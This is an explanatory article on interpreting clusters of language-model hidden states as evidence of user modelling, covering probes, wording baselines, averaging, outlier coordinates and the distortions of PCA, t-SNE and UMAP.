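# Hidden-state clustering as evidence that a language model encodes user identity or preference groups

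## What is claimed when users are said to form clusters inside a language model?

A language model converts its input text into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Researchers who want to know what information about users these lists contain often collect them, reduce each one to a point on a two-dimensional plot, and colour the points by user or by group. If points of one colour sit together, apart from the rest, researchers usually conclude that the model represents its users. The research project *Implicit Personalization* starts from a strong version of this idea, that models "quietly form internal representations of who they're talking to" and condition their answers on them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence of such a "user model" in an open chat model, covering age, gender, education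 and socioeconomic status.

The statement that users form clusters inside a language model combines four claims: that the hidden states of different user groups are separated, that a classifier can distinguish the groups, that the model has added something to what the users' wording already reveals, and that the model uses this information to produce its output. A plot of the hidden states bears directly on only the first claim, which is the weakest.

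### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Most current chat assistants do this with an architecture called the transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

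vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The running total for each token is the *residual stream*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. A *hidden state*, also called an activation, is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Some papers, including *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), use "residual stream" and "hidden state" for the same thing.

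Each hidden state in Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model Chen and colleagues studied, is a vector of 5,120 numbers, so a 200-token prompt yields about a million numbers at each layer. Because attention carries information forward, the hidden state of the last token can reflect anything earlier in the conversation.

### How information about a user gets in

A model with fixed weights computes the same hidden states from the same text. If two users' hidden states differ, the source of that difference affects what a cluster can mean.

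Developers often write user information into the prompt. The recommender in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the model either a written summary of the user's tastes or up to five of the user's recent reviews, and the model then rates an item from 1 to 5. Persistent memory carries user information from one session to the next, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products that have adopted it. The information a system stores can differ a good deal from the information it uses for a given request. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's broad retained user model from the state it assembles for each request, which need not be a literal extract from that model. A stored fact that the system leaves out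 of a request cannot show up in the hidden states for that request.

A conversation can also reveal a user's traits indirectly. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) gives the examples of a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, the phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. Such cues can shift a model's recommendations even though the user has never stated a race or an age. A change in output caused by such cues is called *implicit personalization*.

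Finally, developers can give each user separate parameters. One method, OPPU, trains a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, for every user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids the repeated training by having a second network generate the adapter from the user's profile. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns only one vector per user, reshapes it into a short run of artificial token vectors, combines these with a summary of the user's relevant past records, and places the result before the question. The learned vector, called a *user embedding*, represents one user and exists before any question arrives, whereas the model produces a hidden state only when it reads a prompt.

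If a user's profile contains the words "prefers short answers", a cluster of users who prefer short answers shows that the model has processed those words. If each user has their own embedding, the model receives a different input for each person, so the design itself produces some separation by user. A cluster is more interesting when the input is a review history or an ordinary conversation that doesn't state the preference, because the cluster could then reflect something the model inferred.

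### Identity, attributes and preferences

Four invented users help distinguish the kinds of user information. All of them want to know how much paint to buy for a room that measures four metres by five.

| User | Age | How they write | What they want back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 68 | Full, polite sentences | The number of litres, nothing else |
| Tom | 20 | Lower-case fragments, no punctuation | The number of litres, nothing else |
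| Kemal | 21 | Lower-case fragments, no punctuation | The calculation, step by step |
| Joan | 70 | Full, polite sentences | The calculation, step by step |

Ruth and Tom like the same kind of answer but write very differently. Tom and Kemal write so similarly that either could have typed the other's message, but Tom is satisfied with a number in an answer where Kemal would ask how it was obtained.

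*User identity* means which individual is writing. If hidden states tracked identity, a plot would show four clumps, one for each user. A *user attribute* is a trait that many users share, such as age. Grouping by age pairs Ruth with Joan and Tom with Kemal. A *preference group* is a set of users who want similar outputs, defined by their choices or ratings, not how they write. Grouping by preference pairs Ruth with Tom and Kemal with Joan. A researcher can colour the same points in all three ways, and the colours may separate under one grouping but mix under another. Age and writing style also coincide exactly among these four users, so a clean split between old and young would not show which of the two the model had picked up, a problem that is common in real data.

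Preferences also depend on the question being asked, and *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions. A profile is what a system knows about a user before the question arrives, and it stays the same from one question to the next, whereas a preference belongs to a particular question. Ruth wants only a number when she asks about paint but may well want two pages about a new medicine, so a preference group always has to be defined for some kind of request. Jiang and colleagues wrote 3,504 synthetic personas for cases in which the profile does not resemble the preference at all. For example, a user's chat about work contains hints of their personality, which affects which advice for coping with distress is likely to suit them. The personalization methods they tested mostly relied on surface similarity and did not learn the connection between profile and preference.

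People who write alike may not want the same things, so a link between writing style and preference has to be tested. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) sorted 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, into three clusters by writing style alone, then tested whether style was associated with which models they preferred. Anyone who colours a hidden-state plot by writing style and describes the groups as preference groups is assuming that link.

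The choice of label also matters. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that who the user is can differ from who the model takes the user to be. If Joan isn't forty but writes like a forty-year-old, colouring her points by her real age gives a different plot from colouring them by the age the model would assign her. Her real age is the right label for testing whether the model is correct about her, but the assigned age may be more useful for explaining why it answers her as it does.

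### Four claims of increasing strength

*Separation* is the claim that points from different groups lie apart in the hidden-state space. Suppose a researcher has messages only from Ruth, labeled "short answer", and Kemal, labeled "worked answer". Their points lie far apart, so the researcher reports that the model separates preference groups. Then Tom, who prefers short answers, and Joan, who prefers worked ones, join the study. Tom's fragments land near Kemal's and Joan's sentences land near Ruth's, so any line dividing Ruth's points from Kemal's puts both newcomers in the wrong group.

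What failed there is *decodability*, the claim that a classifier can predict the group from the hidden state on held-out data, meaning data it did not see in training. The usual classifier is a *probe*, a simple and generally linear model trained on hidden states to predict a label. The choice of what to hold out matters a great deal. New messages from Ruth and Kemal would have given a perfect score, while new users gave a score of zero, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Reversals like this do occur. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of true and false statements that one number is larger than another, tested it on "smaller than" statements, and got an accuracy of 0.00, because the cues it had learned now pointed the other way. Holmov and colleagues found a less extreme drop with probes for user attributes in Llama-3.1-8B. Trained on prompts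 that opened with an explicit cue about the user, the probes scored 0.99 on prompts of the same kind and 0.43 on natural conversations. (The measure is macro-F1, which weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1.)

A group may be decodable from the hidden state only because its members word their prompts differently. In a larger population made up mostly of Ruths and Kemals, with few Toms and Joans, a probe would do well on new users, but so would a program that counts capital letters. *Added information* is the claim that the hidden state predicts the group better than the wording of the prompt does. Testing it requires a *wording baseline*, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only word and character counts, which Garg calls a floor. Chen and colleagues' probes predicted a user's age with an accuracy of 0.98 and gender with 0.94. A wording classifier that used no language model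 reached 0.98 and 0.92 on the same conversations. Those conversations were synthetic, written by models playing users with a given trait, so the text contained cues to the trait by design. Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a user model, but leaves open that it does.

"Added" needs some care here. When everything about the user arrives through the prompt, the hidden state is a function of the prompt and cannot contain information about the user that the full prompt lacks. In the notation of information theory, with *G* for the group, *X* for the prompt and *H* for the hidden state computed from it,

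I(*G*; *H*) ≤ I(*G*; *X*)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. What a model can contribute is interpretation. Suppose Kemal remarked, two turns earlier, that he likes to check things for himself. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might connect that remark with wanting to see the calculation, and a word counter fitted to a few hundred prompts would probably miss it. The baseline is a shallow reader on purpose. Per-user adapters and embeddings are an exception to the inequality, since they bring in information that the text of the prompt never held.

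Even then, the model may not use the information it has inferred. A probe could detect the effect of Kemal's remark and clearly outperform the word counts, yet Kemal could still receive the same bare number as Tom. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Use* is the claim that changing the group information inside the model changes its output in the way the preference implies. To test this in a model that does give Kemal his calculation, a researcher would replace the part of the hidden state that distinguishes him with the corresponding part of Tom's, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the answer shrinks to a number. If the answer merely became garbled, that would show only that the edit had some effect.

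Chen and colleagues ran interventions of this general kind on attributes. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed its internal representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. Over 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which setting in 93 to 100 percent of cases. The study therefore offers fairly good evidence that the model's answers depend on attribute information, even though a classifier based on wording can match its accuracy in reading attributes from the model's internal representations. The claims grow in strength, but establishing one does not guarantee the one before it, so each needs its own test. The Hawaii result also concerns only an attribute, not a preference, since nobody had asked low-income travellers whether they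 wanted to hear less about direct flights.

### Which claim matters for which purpose

Decodability alone is enough to raise privacy concerns. If someone with access to stored hidden states can read off Ruth's age, the system exposes it whether or not the model acts on it. Barez and colleagues count audits for sensitive information among the proper uses of probes. The wording baseline still matters when choosing a remedy, because restricting access to the hidden states protects little if anyone who reads Ruth's messages can tell her age.

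An auditor looking for unstated stereotyping needs evidence that the model uses the information it encodes about a user's group. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which dialect alone led models to propose less prestigious jobs for speakers and harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases. A user treated this way cannot see or contest the cue that caused it.

A developer checking that personalization works also needs evidence that the model uses the information it encodes, in this case about preference groups. Tom and Kemal should get different answers to the paint question, and Ruth and Tom should get the same one. A plot with Ruth and Joan on one side and Tom and Kemal on the other would look convincing, but it would give the developer no reason to think that either condition holds.

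## How are hidden states turned into one point per user?

A plot with one point per user requires one vector per user, but a model produces many more. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a 200-token prompt yields 6,400 hidden states, and most users send more than one message. A researcher therefore has to decide what text to feed the model, which layer and token to read, whether to subtract a baseline, whether to average, and how to scale the coordinates. Any of these decisions can create a separation between users or hide one.

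### Prompts and layers

The simplest design has every user ask the same question. Ruth, Tom, Kemal and Joan all asked about paint, so their hidden states can differ only because of their phrasing and whatever else the prompt contained about them. If Ruth had asked about a medicine instead, her point would have moved because of the topic, and a researcher who coloured the points by preference could mistake that shift for a split between preference groups. Logs of real conversations have this problem because people choose their own topics. But fixing the question also removes information, since the topics people choose may reflect what they want.

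The choice of layer affects what kind of similarity the plot shows. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes at each layer of 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell in later layers. They read the hidden state at the word itself, not at the end of a prompt, so the result applies only loosely to plots of users, but it suggests that early layers are more likely than later ones to group users by the particular words they typed.

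If researchers try every layer in a 32-layer model and show only the one with the clearest clusters, that amounts to running 32 tests and reporting the best. They can avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, or by choosing it on one set of users and plotting another.

### Last token or average over tokens

The last token's hidden state is a natural choice for studying how user information might affect the model's answer. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so this is the only state that can reflect the whole prompt, and the model starts its answer from it. In a chat model, the last token is usually a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn and is the same for every user. Without such a marker, one user's message might end in a question mark and another's in a word, and their last-token states may differ for that reason alone.

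The usual alternative is the mean of all the token states in the prompt. It depends less on how a message ends, but it reflects vocabulary and topic more directly, because every word contributes its own vector. It can also dilute a brief cue. If Kemal's remark that he likes to check things for himself takes up 10 of the prompt's 200 tokens, it gets only a twentieth of the weight in the mean.

Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, compared the two approaches on essays whose writers had reported their feelings. One dataset had 10,090 essays by 120 service workers, with ratings of how positive and energetic the writers felt. The other had 1,837 essays by 180 crowd workers responding to news articles, with scores for empathy and distress. A linear regression predicted these scores from the hidden states for writers who were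 not in its training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported scores, averaged over the four outcomes. The single token is the last one for GPT-2 and HaRT, and a special opening token for BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model | Per essay, single token | Per essay, token average | Per user, single token | Per user, token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
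| BERT | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| HaRT | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Token averages usually did better than single tokens, most clearly for users in GPT-2. The comparison isn't quite clean because Soni and colleagues took single tokens from the last layer and averages from the second-to-last, the layers that had suited each method in initial tests. The models are also small by current standards, and a writer's mood probably shows throughout an essay, while a preference for short answers may not. HaRT also maintains a running vector for each author as it processes their texts. That vector, designed to represent the user, reached only 0.38 on its own, well below the plain average of HaRT's token states.

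### One point per conversation or one per user

A user with many conversations can be represented by many points or by their average. Averaging makes groups look tighter by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Suppose that hidden states had only one coordinate. Conversations with users who want short answers centre on 0, and conversations with users who want worked answers centre on 2. Single conversations scatter around these centres in a bell curve with a variance of 16, a standard deviation of 4, because topics and wording vary. A cut at 1 puts about 60 percent of conversations on the correct side, which on a plot looks like one blob. Now replace each user's conversations with their mean. If the conversations vary independently, the mean of *m* of them has 1/*m* of the noise variance:

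variance of a user's mean = 16 / *m*

With 16 conversations per user, the variance falls to 1 and the standard deviation from 4 to 1. The gap between the groups is still 2, so the same cut now sorts 84 percent of users correctly. With 100 conversations per user, it sorts about 99 percent correctly, and the plot shows two separate clusters. The model is the same in all three cases. The averaged plot shows that the groups differ on average over many conversations, but a model answering one request normally has only one conversation to use, and single conversations from the two groups overlap heavily.

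The plot is also distorted when some users have more conversations than others. In this example, the noise variance is 4 for a user with four conversations and 0.16 for a user with 100, so light users end up at the edges of the plot and heavy users near the centres. If heavy users also tend to want different answers, the plot could show a dense core and a loose ring that reflect the amount of data. Drawing the same number of conversations from every user prevents this.

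Averaging also assumes that each person has one stable position to estimate. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) disputes this for simulated users, arguing that a person has several identities, such as employee or parent, and that the situation brings out one of them. Harry and Feng divide the variance in behaviour into differences between people, differences within a person across situations, and noise. They also cite a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74 percent of the variance in 26 traits lay within persons. That figure includes measurement noise, so the real share is lower, and it describes people's writing, not hidden states. If hidden states behaved similarly, averaging ten independent posts per person would cut the within-person share from about 73 percent to about 21 percent. Most of the variation would disappear from the plot, including any that mattered. For example,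 Ruth wants different kinds of answer about paint and about medicine, so her average may land in a region that matches neither request.

In Soni and colleagues' GPT-2 results with averaged tokens, the correlation for positive feeling rose from 0.60 for single essays to 0.75 for users, but the correlation for energy fell from 0.34 to 0.18 and for empathy from 0.69 to 0.52. Part of these declines may come from fitting a regression to fewer than 200 users.

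### Differences from a baseline

A researcher can take the hidden state for a prompt with the user information, subtract the state for a prompt without it, and plot the difference instead of the raw state. This removes much of what the question itself contributes. If the two prompts differ only in the user cue, the comparison is a *matched contrast*, a design that researchers also use with demographic cues.

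Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, built one such vector for each user in LaMP, a benchmark of personalization tasks that draws on people's past writing and ratings. For every query, they searched the user's history for the most relevant material and placed it in front of the query. They then recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and averaged over the user's queries:

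user vector = mean state with history − mean state without history

They used singular value decomposition to find out how many dimensions these vectors occupy. This method finds the directions that account for most of the vectors' total squared length, which the paper calls variance. The table shows how many directions they needed to reach three levels of variance.

| Task | 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
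|---|---|---|---|
| News categorization | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Scholarly titles | 4 | 40 | 203 |
| Tweet paraphrasing | 3 | 32 | 177 |

Each vector has 4,096 coordinates but far fewer directions are needed, so Liu and colleagues conclude that personal information lies in a low-dimensional subspace. The evidence is weaker for news headlines, reported in the appendix, which needed 34, 167 and 368 directions. The maximum possible number of directions also differs by task. The paper reports the 20 directions for news categorization as 7.3 percent of the total, which implies a total of 274. The task's larger training set has 274 users, and 274 vectors can't span more than 274 dimensions, however many coordinates each has.

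They also found that, along the first direction, the users' vectors share a large offset from zero, which the paper calls a collective shift. Along the next few directions, the average is close to zero and individual users spread out around it. The same pattern appeared in the other LaMP tasks and in Qwen2.5-7B.

This describes one cloud of users shifted away from the origin and doesn't show discrete groups. Liu and colleagues did not label users by preference or test for clusters, and we would expect a cloud with a single centre if users differed only by degree.

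The low dimension may also follow largely from the shared offset. The analysis appears to have used uncentred vectors, because the first direction has a large mean, and centring (subtracting the average over users) would have made the mean zero in every direction. For example, if every user shares a shift of length 10 and also has an individual shift of length 5, in a direction that varies from user to user across thousands of dimensions, the squared lengths are 100 and 25. The shared direction then accounts for 80 percent of the total, though it contains nothing about how users differ. Anyone studying user identity needs the number of dimensions after centring.

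Inserting almost any text before a query changes the hidden state of the last token, and similar texts cause similar changes, so the shared shift could come from what the users' histories have in common as texts. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues controlled for length by replacing each user's history with randomly generated text of the same length, which produced a much smaller shift. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but random text also lacks the format of a user history and any connection with the query's subject. A history of scholarly titles could push the model towards writing scholarly titles no matter whose history it was.

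Running the same query with another user's history, retrieved by the same search and cut to the same length, would settle this, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison. If Tom's history moved Ruth's query as far in the shared direction as her own did, that shift would come from having a history rather than from anything about Ruth. Subtracting one result from the other would then cancel the common part and leave what is specific to her history.

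The paper does examine individual users in the scholarly-title task. Among the ten users closest to the collective shift, five of the displayed titles contain a colon or a dash. None of the ten titles at an intermediate distance does, and several use phrases such as "based on" or "using". The ten users farthest away were data errors, with queries such as "An abstract is not available" in place of a real abstract. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a link between the vectors and personal style, but it fits equally well with vectors that only track the text in the prompt. It also shows that the most noticeable points on such a plot can come from missing data.

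The results varied with both layer and task. The number of directions stayed fairly low through the early and middle layers and rose sharply after layer 15, especially for text-generation tasks. It was low again at the final layer, but users no longer shared a direction. When Liu and colleagues plotted users from six tasks together, the two tagging tasks lay close to each other and tweet paraphrasing lay apart, so clusters of tasks could be mistaken for clusters of users in a plot that mixes tasks.

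PerFit personalizes a model by adding trained vectors to its hidden states, first a set shared by all users and then a set for each user. Adding the second stage clearly helped on movie tagging, where accuracy rose from 0.466 to 0.630. On news categorization, it rose from 0.792 to 0.818. But PerFit learns these vectors from users' data, so the gains don't show that the differences measured at layer 16 encode preferences.

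Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in *PersonaFactor* that bears on the shared shift, although they ran it for another purpose. They wrote a list of 13 general considerations for personalizing an answer, such as whether it fits the user's goals or existing knowledge. They then measured how the final prompt token's state shifted when they added either a user's history or the list. After reducing both sets of shifts to 128 dimensions, they compared the subspaces spanned by the three leading directions of each. The overlap was 0.236 in Qwen3-8B and 0.370 in Gemma-3-4B, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and two random subspaces average 3/128, or 0.0234.

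Su and colleagues interpret this as partly shared structure between the effects of histories and those of the factors. However, they used the same list for every user in this analysis, so text with no information about any individual moved the hidden state partly in the same directions as real histories did. This is a good reason to doubt that a shared shift represents users. They also left these vectors uncentred and did not test irrelevant text, so the analysis cannot rule out that any two long insertions would overlap far more than random subspaces do.

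### Outlier coordinates and scaling

Some coordinates of a hidden state take far larger values than the rest, and a few of them can determine nearly all the distances on which a plot relies. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them rogue dimensions. They studied cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way and is a sum with one term per coordinate:

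cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Two users can lie far apart on a plot because of a coordinate that has little influence on the model's answers to them. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in two layers of the model XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained under 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. Straight-line distance gave similar results. They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured the effect on the model's predictions, and found that the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour.

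The rogue dimensions also correlated strongly with token position and punctuation. Ruth's and Tom's messages differ in length and punctuation, so a raw plot could separate the two users through a few coordinates that track those differences.

Newer models also have outliers, but their size varies widely. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for 90 to 95 percent of the variance. This collapse coincided with the outliers, but probe accuracy in those layers remained high. Points can therefore appear to lie almost on a line even when the smaller coordinates still contain the information that would separate them. A finding that user vectors are low-dimensional should be checked for the same effect.

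*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers appear in fixed coordinates on the start token and on tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop, and persist from the early layers through the middle ones. These outliers can distort an average over tokens. If the start token has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens are near zero, the mean is about 100 for a 20-token message and about 50 for a 40-token message. That coordinate would then order users by how much they type. Leaving the start token out of the average removes this particular artefact.

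*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the largest activations to one layer. The residual stream carries them forward from there, so plots from just before and just after that layer may look quite different. Changing a model's design may not remove these outliers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), researchers gave small models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outlier reappeared inside that channel. For now, whoever analyses the hidden states has to handle the outliers.

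Centring alone doesn't solve the problem. It removes a constant offset, which is enough when a coordinate is large but nearly the same for everyone. A coordinate that varies widely still dominates. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 5,119 have a standard deviation of 1, the first contributes about 66 percent of the average squared distance between points. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

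*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

Standardizing gives every coordinate the same variance. In their tests, standardized similarities agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in later layers disappeared. The effect depends on the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports that LLaMA2's similarity scores before and after standardizing had a rank correlation of 0.960 on naturalistic English sentences and 0.650 on neutral ones, so standardizing reordered many of the pairs in the neutral sentences.

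Standardizing is risky because it gives a coordinate that contains mostly noise the same weight as one that distinguishes users well. It also matters which data the means are computed from. Subtracting each user's own mean puts every user's average at zero, which erases the differences between users. If all users answered the same questions, subtracting each question's mean instead removes the topic and keeps those differences.

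## What do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve, and what do they distort?

Each user is represented by a vector with several thousand coordinates, but a plot shows only two, so most distances between users can't be preserved. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) notes that keeping the distances among 10,000 points accurate to within 20 percent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. PCA keeps the directions in which the points vary most. t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours together but distort distances to do so. The same gap between two groups of dots can therefore mean different things depending on the method.

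### PCA: directions of greatest variance

PCA, or principal component analysis, looks for the straight directions along which the points spread out most. If *xᵢ* is the vector for user *i* and *x̄* is the average over *n* users, the covariance matrix describes the spread:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)ᵀ

The first principal component is the unit vector *w₁* that makes *w₁*ᵀ*Cw₁*, the variance along that direction, as large as possible. The second, *w₂*, does the same among directions at right angles to the first. User *i* then appears on the plot at

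(*w₁*ᵀ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*), *w₂*ᵀ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*))

PCA retains at least as much of the variance as any other linear map to two dimensions (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*).

Each axis of a PCA plot is a direction in the hidden-state space, so the share of the total variance that the plot covers can be calculated. That share may be as small as 8 percent. Projecting the data onto these axes can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two users who are 5 units apart on the plot are therefore at least 5 units apart in the hidden-state space, but users who overlap on the plot may be far apart in a direction it omits.

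PCA ignores labels, so a difference between preference groups shows up only if it is among the largest sources of variance. Two equally large groups whose centres are a distance *g* apart add *g*²/4 to the variance in that direction. Two topics that are 10 apart therefore add 25, while two preference groups that are 4 apart add 4, so topic gets an earlier axis. A PCA plot can also merge groups when there are many of them, because ten centres can span nine directions and the plot shows only two. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives an example with points drawn from ten bell-shaped clouds whose centres are half a radius apart. PCA merged the clouds into one, while t-SNE showed ten clusters.

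PCA can also show patterns that are accidents of the sample. Chari and Pachter note that when all points are about equally far apart, a PCA plot amounts to a random projection and can display apparent structure and outliers. A few hundred users in thousands of dimensions can be close to equally far apart.

Some researchers skip the centring step in PCA. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts) applies PCA to hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMA without subtracting the mean, in order to preserve the position of the origin. An offset shared by all users can then dominate the first axis, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' analysis.

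### t-SNE: matching neighbour probabilities

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, turns distances into probabilities. For each user *i*, it gives every other user *j* a share that falls off with distance:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖² / 2*σᵢ*²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *xₖ*‖² / 2*σᵢ*²)

The width *σᵢ* differs from user to user. The researcher chooses one *perplexity* for all users, and the program adjusts each *σᵢ* until the entropy of that user's shares, in bits, equals log₂ of the perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with a sizeable share. If Ruth had ten equally close neighbours and nobody else nearby, each would have a share of 0.1 and the perplexity of her shares would be 10.

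The program then averages the two directions to get one affinity per pair, *pᵢⱼ* = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*. Positions *yᵢ* on the plot have affinities of their own, which fall off more slowly with distance:

*qᵢⱼ* = (1 + ‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖*yₖ* − *yₗ*‖²)⁻¹

From some starting layout, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

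KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *pᵢⱼ* log(*pᵢⱼ* / *qᵢⱼ*)

This measure penalises separating neighbours more than it penalises placing distant points together. If the plot separates two neighbours, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.001, the pair adds 0.023 to the sum. If it places two distant points together, with those values reversed, the pair changes the sum by only −0.0023. (Single terms can be negative, though the total cannot.) The layout therefore mainly reflects which points are close to each other in the original data.

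Users who sit together in a t-SNE plot are mostly near one another in the original space, but the sizes of the clusters are unreliable. If users who want short answers lie about 1 unit apart and users who want worked answers lie about 10 apart, the widths *σᵢ* in the second group are about ten times larger and the shares are about the same, so the two groups can appear equally large and equally dense. Gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because once two groups are far enough apart, the affinity between them is practically zero and stays there even if the real distance grows tenfold.

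The starting layout also affects a t-SNE plot. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran a standard implementation on points along a simple line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and the later steps could not untangle it. Users who differ only by degree, such as in how much detail they like, might form such a line, and a badly tangled plot of them could look like several groups.

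### UMAP: a neighbour graph with attraction and repulsion

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a graph. For each user, the program finds the *k* nearest neighbours, a number usually called n_neighbors, and gives each link a weight:

*w*(*i*→*j*) = exp(−max(0, *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) − *ρᵢ*) / *σᵢ*)

Here *d* is distance and *ρᵢ* is the distance from user *i* to the nearest neighbour. The program sets *σᵢ* so that the weights add up to log₂ *k*. With 16 neighbours, the total is 4. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1 and the other 15 share the remaining 3. The weights in the two directions then combine into one:

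*wᵢⱼ* = *w*(*i*→*j*) + *w*(*j*→*i*) − *w*(*i*→*j*) *w*(*j*→*i*)

In the second phase, the program lays the graph out in two dimensions. Closeness on the plot is *vᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + *a*‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖²ᵇ), and the program minimizes

−Σ [*wᵢⱼ* log *vᵢⱼ* + (1 − *wᵢⱼ*) log(1 − *vᵢⱼ*)]

The first term pulls linked users together, and the second pushes unlinked users apart. The constants *a* and *b* come from the min_dist setting, which controls how tightly points can pack. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced the method in *UMAP*, call min_dist "essentially aesthetic". How dense a cluster looks therefore depends partly on a display setting, not only on the users.

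Subtracting *ρᵢ* has a similar effect to the adjustable widths in t-SNE. A user whose nearest neighbour is 50 units away has as strong a link to that neighbour as a user whose nearest neighbour is 5 units away. The graph therefore loses most of the information about how isolated each user is before the layout begins. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes DensMAP, a version of UMAP designed to preserve density.

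The choice of n_neighbors in UMAP can create or remove groups. With a low value, the graph tends to break into many small pieces. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on random points that filled a cube evenly, and low values produced structure that came only from sampling noise. Chari and Pachter changed n_neighbors from 5 to 50 on data from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. At one setting, some cell populations seemed to exist under only one of the two growth conditions, but not at the other setting. Changing the perplexity of t-SNE over the same range had similar effects.

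UMAP samples pairs of points at random when pushing points apart, so its layout changes from run to run. In tests on a million blood-cell measurements, McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP layouts of subsamples agreed with the full layout much better than t-SNE layouts did. They advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's approximations can then give poor layouts. Much of the data on users is below that size. For example, the news-categorization task that Liu and colleagues analysed had 274 points.

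### What the proofs establish

The mathematical case for t-SNE assumes that the data have clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger analysed the opening phase of the algorithm, called early exaggeration, in which the program multiplies all the affinities *pᵢⱼ* by a constant. They assumed that affinities within each cluster are high enough, that the constant and the step size lie in a suitable range, and that all points start close together on the plot. Under these conditions, each cluster on the plot shrinks exponentially to a small size that depends on the affinities between its members and points outside it.

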